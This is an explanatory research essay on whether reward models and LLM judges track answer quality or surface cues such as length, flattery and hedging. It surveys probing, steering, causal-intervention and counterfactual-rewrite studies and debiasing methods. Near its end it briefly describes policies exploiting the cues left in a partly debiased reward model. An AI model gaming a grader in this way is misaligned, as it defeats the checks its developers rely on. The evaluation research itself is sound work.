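Steering adds a direction v, scaled by α, to a network's activations. The direction often comes from a probe, or from subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for correct ones. At the last layer of a reward model, where the score is a weighted sum of the activations with weights w, steering changes every score by the same amount, α(w·v). It can't change which answer scores higher, so it is only informative in earlier layers. A large α can also push the activations into states that no input would produce. The most convincing results are specific. In Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of Othello moves, Nanda and colleagues steered the activations to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", and the model then predicted moves that fitted the altered board.

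All these methods require the researcher to choose a property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead looks for candidates. It is a second network, which rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(E·h + e), ĥ = D·f + d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, f lists how active each feature is, and each column of D is the direction for one feature. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while penalising the sum of the entries in f, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers then read the inputs that activate a feature most, name the feature, and steer the model by changing the feature's value. Yetman describes the best-known case, in which Templeton and colleagues set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its original value. The model brought up the bridge unprompted and claimed to be the bridge.

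The name of an SAE feature is a researcher's interpretation of some examples, so a feature named "correct answer" still has to pass the other tests. The SAE's reconstruction ĥ also never matches the activation h exactly, so the property of interest may be in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

### A grader that seems to use correctness

A hypothetical example shows how these tests can go wrong together. Suppose the last layer of a reward model has two activations. One is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones, and the other is 1 for answers that show their working and −1 for those that don't. The head gives the correctness activation a weight of 0 and the working activation a weight of 1.01. In the available data, every correct answer shows its working and no wrong answer does, so correct answers score 2.02 higher than wrong ones.

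A researcher trains a probe for correctness on these data, starting with its weights at zero. The two activations are always equal, so the probe gives them equal weight, and its direction v is (0.71, 0.71). It classifies every new answer correctly, and its accuracy drops to 50% with shuffled labels. Removing v from the activations eliminates the difference in score between correct and wrong answers. The grader therefore appears to use correctness.

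The researcher then adds equal numbers of wrong answers with working and correct answers without it. A probe retrained on all four kinds has the direction (1, 0).

| Answer | Activations (correctness, working) | Score | Score after removing the original probe's direction | Score after removing the retrained probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with working | (1, 1) | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |
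| Wrong, without working | (−1, −1) | −1.01 | 0 | −1.01 |
| Wrong, with working | (−1, 1) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Correct, without working | (1, −1) | −1.01 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The last column shows that correctness plays no part in the score. An SAE trained on the original data would probably have missed this too, because an answer with activations (1, 1) incurs a penalty of 2 if each activation has its own feature, but only 1.41 if a single feature lies along the diagonal. Patching both activations between a correct answer with working and a wrong one without it would have carried over the whole 2.02. Comparing two answers that both show their working but differ in one digit of the result reveals the problem, because their scores are equal before any patching.

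### Decodable, influential or used

The example separates three claims that people often conflate. Correctness is decodable from this grader, because a probe can read it from the activations. The activation for working influences the verdict, because changing it changes the score. The third claim, that the grader used correctness to reach its verdict, is false.

A component can influence a verdict without carrying any information about quality. For example, one component might mark where the answer begins. Removing it might make accuracy collapse because later layers could no longer locate the text to grade. Removing a component that carries information about correctness would have the same effect. To show that the grader uses correctness, a researcher has to change only the information a component carries about correctness and find that the verdict shifts as it should for a more or less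 correct answer.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw a related distinction between explanations that match only a model's outputs and ones that also match its intermediate steps. The explanation "It rewards correct answers" matches every output of the invented grader on the original data but misdescribes the grader's intermediate steps.

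### Testing for misrepresentation

Harding's test for misrepresentation is to intervene on a model's activations and correct them. In her example, the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activations so that probes detect a noun, while leaving other properties alone, should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

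The same method can diagnose a grader's mistakes. Suppose the fitted grader from the running example, which gives 2.02 for correctness and 0.92 for each unit of length, prefers a wrong answer to a shorter correct one. If the wrong answer is one unit longer and its state for correctness is high, it scores 2.94 against 2.02. Setting the state to low reduces its score to 0.92 and repairs the ranking. If the wrong answer is three units longer and the state is already low, it scores 2.77 from length alone. In that case the state is already right, and the developer should look at how the head weighs length.

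However, setting the state to low would repair the first ranking even if the state stood for shown working, because the change adds 2.02 either way. This is why Harding requires that the correction leave other properties unchanged. If researchers can't change the information the activations carry about correctness without also changing the information they carry about working, she allows that it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

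Conflict pairs help distinguish between the candidates. If a state tracks correctness, it should usually indicate the correct answer in these pairs, and its occasional errors shouldn't consistently follow one cue. If it tracks working, it will indicate the wrong answer whenever that answer shows its working. On Millikan's theory, such a state could still represent correctness, though badly, as the vervets' alarm call represents eagles. The pattern of errors is therefore better evidence about what the network responds to than about what its states are for.

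### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

Yetman drops the misrepresentation criterion. On his account, four conditions are jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. He argues that a system can succeed with an inaccurate representation and fail with an accurate one. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who stays on them, while a driver who reads an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, which requires belief-like states to be accurate, also calls the criterion redundant for its purposes.

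The map examples show that an accurate representation doesn't guarantee success, and that success is possible with a partly inaccurate one. But the side streets on the first map are still wrong, and the second driver misused a correct map. The criterion is worth keeping here because someone repairing a grader needs to know whether a state is false or the head is handling a true state badly.

Yetman also objects to tying representation to a task. Someone with a map of Toronto can find a way between any two points in the city, and saying that the map "represents the streets for the trip from Union Station to the Eaton Centre" would not explain that ability. This objection raises the standard of evidence for graders. Tests on arithmetic support the claim that a state represents correctness in arithmetic. If the state represents correctness in general, it should also respond to a false date or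 a bug in code, which researchers can check.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement about representation to different research aims. They distinguish whether a state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system uses it. Some researchers call any state that carries information a representation. This definition is enough for studying how a network transforms its input, but it doesn't allow for a representation to be wrong. A person who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach to the wrong side, although their visual system carries as much information as before.

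Other researchers also require the information to be useful or in a usable format, and they typically test this with linear probes. The signals leaving the retina, for example, carry information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them further before it can easily identify the object. Under this notion, errors are possible relative to the task and the kind of probe the researcher assumes, but the state may still have no effect on the system. A third group requires that the system actually use the information, which takes interventions to establish. Even then, it can remain unsettled what the state represents, as it has for the frog. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which notion of representation they used in their own thinking and which they used in publications. Nobody reported using a more demanding notion in publications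 than in their thinking.

### When does an intervention justify talk of content?

Geiger and colleagues propose a test based on causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm whose variables have a meaning, then maps states of the network to those variables. The mapping is good if intervening on the network and translating the resulting state into the algorithm's variables gives the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it.

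One example is a task that shows two pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and two faces. The correct response is yes if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm for this task has one variable for "the shapes are the same", another for "the faces are the same", and a third that compares them. If researchers can map a state of the network to the faces variable, they can test the mapping by replacing that state with its value from a trial in which the faces differ. The output should change exactly as the algorithm predicts. If it always does, the state's role gives it the content "these two faces are the same". In a network that had learned the task, no group of individual activations played this role, but the algorithm fitted after researchers rotated the layer's coordinates.

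Intervention tests only work if there are limits on the mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that if any mapping is allowed, then under weak assumptions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. A successful intervention found through an arbitrarily complicated mapping is therefore poor evidence of what the network represents. Researchers often allow only linear mappings, though nobody has shown that this is always the right restriction.

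The disjunction problem also arises here. If a network treats one pair of different faces as the same, a researcher can rewrite the variable as "the same, or this pair", and the altered algorithm will fit without error. To say that the network made a mistake, the researcher has to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues defend this preference by arguing that simpler algorithms are likely to predict more about new cases.

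### Do engineers need more than a correlation?

On a deflationary view, engineers don't need a theory of representation. They can define "represents correctness" by whatever measurement serves their purpose, such as a probe's accuracy. Baker and colleagues come close to this view. They find that different notions of representation suit different projects, and think it therefore matters much less which of them is real representation.

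A correlation alone gives no information about inputs that break it. In the invented grader, the activation for working agrees with correctness on every answer in the original data. If it represented correctness, the score for a wrong answer that shows its working should usually be −1.01, but it is 1.01. The claim that a state represents quality also predicts that the model will use that state on unfamiliar material. Geiger and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues on tasks such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers. Finding the variables that a model used in these tasks helped predict how it would behave on variants, such as prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

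The stronger notion sometimes adds nothing. If a grader will only filter answers from the same source as the test set, its developer only needs to know its accuracy on that set. The stronger notion also can't help choose between two descriptions of a state that agree on every possible input, such as "cows" and "undetached cow parts". Once researchers have run the conflict pairs and the interventions, calling the state a representation adds no predictions beyond their results. An operational definition is therefore fine for engineers, provided that it includes those tests as well as a probe's accuracy.

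### History and outside consumers

None of these tests detects a reward model's history. The copy assembled by chance would give the same results as the original on every probe and patch, whatever the historical theories imply about its states.

Harding deliberately sets this aside by stipulating the task, but the results then depend on which task the researcher chooses. In the running example, the grader uses length if its task is to predict the raters' choices, but length slightly hinders it if its task is to predict which answer is correct. The activations don't determine which task is the right one.

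Experiments on a network also cannot reveal consumers outside it. Baker and colleagues mention a security system that identifies a person from recordings of their brain activity. The system uses the pattern as a signature and ignores whatever it represented in the brain, so experiments on the brain alone would not reveal this use. For a grader, the facts about outside use are in the training records and the code that acts on its scores.

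## What do graders respond to when quality and its usual signs come apart?

Companies that sell access to a grader don't usually let customers read its activations, but behavioural tests only require sending it text and looking at the scores. A researcher edits the prompt or the answer and compares the scores before and after. These tests can't identify the internal state that produced a score, but they can make quality conflict with its usual signs and show which one the score follows.

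### Grading a solution without its question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the input to four reward models for mathematics. They deleted the question, replaced it with a different one, randomized its numbers, or removed steps from the solution. For the smallest model, they measured how much the score of each of 32 solutions per problem changed, in either direction. Deleting the question changed the scores least. Changing the numbers in the question had a much larger effect, as did cutting the solution down to its final answer.

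They then had each model pick the best of several solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, best of 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B outcome model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
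| Llama 8B process model, best of 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the models lose 7% to 29% of the gain from selection, so most of that gain comes from the solution alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that people have overstated how much the models understand the problem.

The results support a weaker claim. A reader can often reconstruct a problem from its solution and spot arithmetic errors without seeing the question. The solutions being compared are also all attempts at the same problem, so the question seldom helps to tell them apart. Changing the question's numbers makes nearly every solution wrong, so a grader that tracked correctness should change its scores a lot. (The scores should fall, but the experiment measured only the size of the change.) With a swapped question, such a grader would have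 no good solution to pick and would do about as well as no selection. Three of the four models did roughly that. The smallest kept about half its gain, so its scores partly rank solutions by something unrelated to the question.

A solution is correct if its steps are coherent and it answers the question asked. Among serious attempts at the same problem, coherent solutions tend to be correct, so a grader that responded only to coherence would look accurate. One way to test for this is to have the grader compare a flawless solution to a slightly different problem with a clumsy but correct solution to the right one. Unless it scores the correct solution higher, we have no more reason to think its score represents correctness than coherence.

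### Changing one attribute at a time

Some surface cues are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers, and measures the share of an answer that repeats words from the prompt. Comparing a grader's average scores for long and short answers gives a badly misleading measure of its length bias when length and quality are correlated.

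In the running example, the fitted grader's scores average 2.54 for the longer answers and 0.40 for the shorter ones. The difference of 2.13 is more than twice the 0.92 that length itself adds. The grader with no length term still scores the longer answers 1.39 higher on average, because they are correct more often.

Counterfactual testing avoids this by changing one attribute of an answer and holding everything else fixed. A language model can do the rewriting, but it rarely changes only what it was asked to. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite a film review full of typos so that it no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o did so but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone comparing only these two scores would conclude that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

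Their remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o put the opening vowel back but not the typos, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions have clean spelling, so comparing them gives an effect of zero, as it should. For an answer y that starts out with the attribute, the estimate is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

where R is the reward, Re(y, 0) is the rewrite without the attribute, and the outer Re(…, 1) puts it back. For an answer that starts without the attribute, the order is reversed. The average of δ over many answers estimates the attribute's effect.

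Reber and colleagues tested the double rewrite by adding more and more typos to reviews that began with a vowel. The plain comparison of averages and the single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. The method assumes that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that those changes add to the reward separately from the attribute under test.

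On several leading reward models, the double rewrite showed much smaller effects of length than the plain comparison did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mostly an artefact of bad measurement. That may go too far, because the first assumption is doubtful for length. A model told to lengthen an answer tends to add facts, and one told to shorten it tends to drop some, so the two versions can still differ in content after the second rewrite. But their warning about measurement applies to much of the older evidence. One reward model, designed to correct another's length bias, had improved less than the plain comparison suggested and may have started to penalise complexity instead.

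### Length, jargon, flattery and doubt

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make answers longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. They tested four reward models trained on the same Skywork preference data, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each attribute, three people also judged each of 100 pairs. These human judgments matter because a list can be a real improvement, so a grader's preference for lists is a flaw only if it is stronger than it should be.

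The graders disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. For reward models, the disagreement rate was about 15% for lists but over 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is no better than chance. LLM judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people and a similar rate for reward models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the presence of a cue correlated with which answer was chosen. Averaged across the five attributes, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. So on these pairs the model did not match the human preferences it was meant to predict. One source appears to be its training data, where raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer in a pair had one. Lists may have come with better content in those data, whereas the rewritten pairs hold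 content fixed. Retraining on extra pairs in which the inflated answer loses reduced the disagreement only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Newer reward models don't always favour long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The test used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words), and a padded version of the correct answer at 477 words. An old model built on DeBERTa did no better than chance at choosing between the two shorter answers, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several of the newer models gave correct answers lower scores when they were padded, sometimes lower than a shorter wrong answer. Their developers had curated the training data to stop them from favouring length, and seem to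 have overcorrected.

All five models gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions with known solutions. When the correct answer carried this hedge, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When an answer was wrong, every model scored the confident version higher than the hedged one, though a good grader should do the opposite.

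Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction for each from the final activations. Once the hedging direction was removed, every model preferred the hedged version on questions it had ranked wrongly and the confident version on questions it had ranked correctly, a sensible response to uncertainty that the bias had masked. The method did not work well for flattery or for some models' preference for the writing style of particular language models.

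Rubrics don't remove the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which criteria that reward the presence of something made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight. Answers that met more of these criteria tended to be longer, but meeting criteria about what to leave out had no such link with length. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a rubric-based reward model to preferences that a Gemma model had given while following Claude's constitution, a set of written principles. The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. A rubric's weights are visible, however, and when the researchers increased the penalty on sycophancy, the ratings depended much less on whether users had said they liked the content.

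### Every possible one-word answer

In all the tests described so far, the researchers chose which cue to look for. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead scored every possible one-token answer. This is the study mentioned earlier that found "Love" and "Freedom" as answers to what the greatest thing ever is. It covered ten open reward models, scoring about 128,000 tokens with each Llama-based model and 256,000 with each Gemma-based one.

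The lowest scores are more informative than the highest. A small Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs, profanities and words for violence. A Llama-based model from the same developer gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but its second-lowest score went to "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that the names of some groups occur mainly in the unsafe answers that raters rejected. If so, the model has learned to use the name as a sign of a hateful answer and marks it down even when nothing hateful is said.

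The models also tended to give common words higher scores. All ten did so when the question used "best" instead of "greatest". This was partly because common words are often pleasant, and only two models still showed the effect after the researchers controlled for sentiment. When the question used "worst", however, eight still showed it after the same control. How common a word is has little to do with whether it answers the question, and the researchers suspect that the preference carries over from pretraining.

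Christian and colleagues compared the models with volunteers who had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts on a website. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It averaged 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between one model and another. Ignoring ties, a model ordered about 65% of pairs of items the same way as people did, and about 78% the same way as another model. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th out of some 7,500 items, while the models on average ranked it near 6,600th.

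The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, so a low τ with their ranking does not measure the models' error. The disagreement among the models is harder to dismiss, because they all ranked near the top of the same leaderboard and a developer might have treated them as interchangeable. Where the question has no right answer, their differences show how much preference training left undetermined, as the later study of values inherited from pretraining also found. But the models share the mistake of ranking group names low, so averaging several of them would not remove it.

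### Training graders to ignore the cues

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, discussed above for its account of length and formatting, also proposes a remedy called Crome. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that should make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these attributes, and the better version becomes the preferred one in a new training pair.

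Crome also needs pairs that teach the grader what to ignore. Srivastava and colleagues take two existing answers, place them under an unrelated question, and label the pair a tie, since neither answer is any use there. For a score gap Δ, the loss on such a pair is

−½[log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(−Δ)]

which is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ is zero. In the running example, both answers would now be wrong, so only length could separate them. The fitted grader's gap of 0.92 gives a loss of 0.80, and training would push the length weight down. Nobody has to name length in advance. These pairs also penalise a grader that scores a solution without regard to the question, as the smallest model in the consistency study partly did.

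On RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters scored 81.2% with ordinary training and 87.8% with Crome. *RRM* (2024), an earlier method that also adds training pairs to reduce reliance on surface cues, reached 82.5%. Crome's largest gains over RRM were in safety and reasoning. GPT-4 also compared the answers that the Crome and ordinary models picked from 32 candidates. It rated Crome's pick better in 44.8% of cases, the ordinary model's better in 21.9%, and the rest as ties.

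The improvement is partial. In the version that gives each answer a single score, Crome did worse than RRM on RewardBench's Chat-Hard pairs for two of the three base models. Harmless changes such as paraphrasing or stray punctuation still cut the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Crome model by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome also gets its list of attributes from Gemini, so if Gemini treats a confident tone as a sign of expertise, Crome will train the grader to reward that tone. Crome still scored 85.2% on RewardBench when a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, replaced Gemini, so the method doesn't depend entirely on Gemini.

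Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the network instead of the data. Their method, CausalRM, splits the final activations into two parts and passes only one, which they call causal, to the reward head. A second head predicts the raters' choices from the other part, and training adjusts the network to make those predictions fail. One further loss term keeps the causal part small, and another ensures that the two parts together retain what the original activations contained.

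CausalRM was 70.1% accurate on mathematics and 72.3% on dialogue, compared with 67.9% and 70.6% for a standard reward model. The effect on training was larger. Policies trained against CausalRM got 74.0% of final answers right on the mathematics test sets, compared with 67.8% for those trained against the standard model.

The researchers also planted a cue by putting "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained on these pairs, then tested with the phrase on 30% of both kinds. The standard model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on average and CausalRM lost 1.7. This is a strong result, but the method doesn't obviously explain it. "Causal" here means useful for predicting the labels, and the phrase was very useful in the altered data. When only one answer in a pair had it, that answer was the preferred one 94% of the time. Training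 should therefore have moved information about the phrase out of the part that the reward head ignores and into the part it reads. Perhaps the pressure to keep that second part small removed the information, but if so, a cue that predicted choices even better might survive.

Yang and colleagues also report that CausalRM's average reward hardly varied with answer length. But they compared different answers of different lengths, a kind of comparison that Reber and colleagues showed to be unreliable. For example, longer solutions may belong to harder problems.

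### Does a bias show that quality goes untracked?

A defender of reward models can reply that a bias towards length shows only that length has some influence on the score. Quality may have more influence, and a biased reward model could still measure it, just as a kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too high still measures weight.

A grader that tracks quality may also have good reason to use length, even if its raters never erred, because length is useful evidence when the grader measures quality imperfectly. Suppose the raters in the running example always chose the correct answer, but the grader's detector for correctness is right in only 90% of pairs, with errors unrelated to length. The correct answer is still the longer one in 80% of pairs. The best fit then gives the detector a weight of ln(0.90/0.10), or 2.20, and length a weight of ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39. *Causality as the Statistical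 Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation with the same outcome. Preferences depended only on content, but the reward model had a noisy measure of content, and ordinary regression gave length a weight of about 0.53.

If the detector is instead right in 75% of pairs, its weight drops to 1.10, below the 1.39 for length, so the grader always puts the longer answer first. It gets every conflict pair wrong, even though it contains a state that usually detects correctness. A very low score on conflict pairs therefore shows only that the cue outweighed any tracking inside the grader, and that tracking may still be substantial.

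Several benchmarks of conflict pairs now exist, and *BiasReducer* (2026) uses three of them. RM-Bench-Hard sets style against quality, and JudgeBiasBench has separate sets for seven cues, including length, assertiveness and appeals to authority. Arena-StyleConflict collects cases where people preferred the shorter or plainer answer, so it tests whether a grader can predict people's approval, rather than quality, when style favors the other answer.

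Results on the older RewardBench allow a rough comparison of the weights on quality and on the cues. Most of its Chat-Hard pairs contain a worse answer designed to look good, while in ordinary Chat pairs the better answer usually looks better too. If quality adds *a* to the gap between two scores, and the cues add *b* on Chat and subtract *b* on Chat-Hard, accuracy should be about sigmoid(*a* + *b*) on Chat and sigmoid(*a* − *b*) on Chat-Hard. The table applies this to the single-score reward models of Srivastava and colleagues.

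| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Quality (a) | Cues (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, ordinary training | 97.3% | 58.9% | 1.96 | 1.61 |
| Gemma 9B, Crome | 96.3% | 65.8% | 1.95 | 1.30 |
| Qwen 7B, ordinary training | 97.2% | 46.3% | 1.70 | 1.85 |
| Qwen 7B, Crome | 96.9% | 58.7% | 1.90 | 1.55 |
| Gemma 2B, ordinary training | 94.3% | 38.3% | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 2B, Crome | 92.7% | 53.6% | 1.35 | 1.20 |

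By this estimate, quality has substantial weight in all six models, which supports the defender. But in two of the three models with ordinary training, the cues have more weight than quality, so comparing these models to a slightly wrong kitchen scale understates their error. Crome lowers the weight of the cues by 0.3 to 0.4. The true weight of the cues is probably somewhat lower in all six models, because the answers in Chat-Hard pairs are also closer in quality, and the calculation attributes that added difficulty to the cues.

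The column for quality is more uncertain because it includes anything that accompanies the better answer in both sets of pairs, such as coherence or the right technical terms. New conflict pairs can test for such a feature only once somebody has thought of it. Removing a known cue may also leave the grader relying on others. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that after one bias in a reward model is corrected, a policy trained against that model tends to exploit the remaining cues that correlate with the corrected one, so a developer who has corrected a length bias should next check the cues that used to accompany length.

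## Do graders hold information about quality that their verdicts do not show?

A grader that detects correctness but gives more weight to length can get every conflict pair wrong, and its verdicts then look the same as those of a grader that can't detect correctness at all. One way to tell the two apart is to train a probe on the grader's activations and check whether the probe picks the better answer in pairs the grader gets wrong.

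In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did this with 64 open-weight evaluators (55 LLM judges and 9 reward models), ranging from 0.36 to 405 billion parameters, on 14 existing datasets. Their main results come from 50 of the judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer usually looks better.

### How LLMBar was built

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a benchmark that tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. It has 100 pairs adapted from existing preference data and 319 adversarial pairs. Expert annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time, compared with 63% and 66% on two earlier benchmarks. LLMBar's human labels are therefore a fairly good proxy for quality, which here means doing what the instruction asks.

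For 134 of the adversarial pairs, the researchers took an instruction and searched the same dataset for a similar one that asked for something different. They paired a weak 7-billion-parameter model's answer to the first instruction with an existing answer to the second, written by a stronger model or a person. Both are judged as answers to the first instruction, so the stronger writer's answer tends to read better but does the wrong task. In another 139 pairs, ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote the worse answer. The researchers ran ChatGPT-based judges eight times on each candidate pair and discarded the pair if most verdicts were right. They constructed the remaining 46 pairs by hand.

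Judges score low on the adversarial pairs partly because of how the researchers selected them, so this low accuracy is weak evidence of how often judges err on ordinary answers. GPT-4 with a plain prompt still chose correctly on 73.1% of the adversarial pairs.

### What the probes recovered

Each of the 50 judges compared the two answers in both orders, and Mukherjee and Sitaram averaged the results to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The averaged verdicts agreed with the human labels on only 45.6% of the adversarial pairs, although the same judges had a median accuracy of 89% on easier pairs. Without averaging, agreement was 48.3%. A judge that always picks the first answer is right about half the time, so position bias had been pulling the accuracy towards 50%.

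For each judge, the researchers then took the activations at the point where it gives its verdict, compressed them to 48 numbers, and trained a small probe on those numbers. On pairs held out from training, the probes picked the better answer 84.6% of the time.

| Method of choosing on adversarial LLMBar | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders | 45.6% |
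| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Probe on the activations | 84.6% |
| Probe after removal of nine surface features | 68.6% |
| The same probe with shuffled labels | 50.7% |

The probe needs controls because always choosing the shorter answer (second row) comes within 4.7 points of it without assessing either answer. The probe was trained on labelled LLMBar pairs, and length is easy to read from a judge's activations, so the probe could have learned only that shorter answers win on this benchmark.

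To control for this, the researchers predicted each activation from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted values. A probe trained on these differences still reached 68.6%, and it beat the version with shuffled labels for all 50 judges. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the probe reached 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%.

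This control may remove some information about quality along with length, because the two are correlated on LLMBar. It may also remove too little, because the nine features don't identify the writer. In the 134 pairs built from neighbouring instructions, the better answer came from the weak model, so a probe that detected that model's style could choose correctly without comparing either answer with the instruction.

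### The surface-confound score

The gap between probe and verdict varies a lot between benchmarks. Mukherjee and Sitaram propose predicting where it will be large with a surface-confound score, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two answers. The table gives this score for the eight benchmarks of paired answers, with averages over the 50 judges. The probe here is a smaller one that takes a single number from each layer, the verdict produced by applying the judge's own output layer to that layer's activations (a technique called the logit lens).

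| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders averaged | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
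| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% |

The probe beats the one-order verdict on all eight benchmarks, by 11.7 points on average, and the gain is positive in all 21 model families. But averaging the verdicts from both orders achieves 4.8 points of that gain without using activations. On the last four benchmarks, this averaging does about as well as the probe.

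Across the eight benchmarks, the score's rank correlation with the probe's gain over the one-order verdict is 0.90, and it stays at 0.90 after controlling for the judges' accuracy. Scores from one run correlated at 0.95 with the gains in a second run. As a rule of thumb, the researchers suggest reading a judge's activations when the score is above about 75%.

A probe that had learned only length would produce much the same correlation, so the correlation does not show that judges have more information about quality that their verdicts do not show on the benchmarks with high scores. The length-only classifier's gain over the verdict ranges from 34 points on RewardBench 2 to −6 on HH-RLHF, and the rank correlation between this gain and the score, calculated from the table, is 0.93. On RewardBench 2, the surface features alone predict the label 98% of the time, and with those features removed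 the probe does only 8.6 points better than with shuffled labels. The score is more useful as a warning that length alone could explain a probe's success.

If surface cues cause the gap, probing should not help when a judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric, since there is no second answer that could be longer or come first. Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted this and tested it on 80 scores from each of two datasets of human rubric scores for Indian languages. The probes had no advantage. On one dataset, the correlation with human scores was −0.006 for the judges' own scores and 0.017 for the probe. On the other, it was 0.013 for the judges' scores and −0.053 for the probe.

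These numbers support the prediction only weakly, because all four are close to zero. The judges' scores had almost no relation to the human scores, so the activations may not have contained readable information about quality either. Eighty scores may also be too few to train a probe.

### Changing a verdict from the middle of the network

The researchers also intervened on 41 of the judges by replacing the activations at the verdict position with those from a run with the two answers swapped. They tried this patch at ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and recorded the shallowest depth at which it changed most verdicts. The median was 0.58 of the way through the network, while the logit lens first showed the final verdict at about 0.91. In a 32-layer network, the patch can change the verdict from about layer 19, but the output layer can't decode the verdict until about layer 29. In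 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the patch took effect at an earlier layer than the one where the lens first showed the verdict.

So the middle layers already hold information that determines the verdict, in a form that later layers can use. This information may not be an assessment of quality. Swapping the answers moves the longer answer as well as the better one, so the patch would also change the verdict of a judge that relied only on length. There was also almost no correlation (0.06) between how early a patch could change a judge's verdict and how much the probe gained on that judge.

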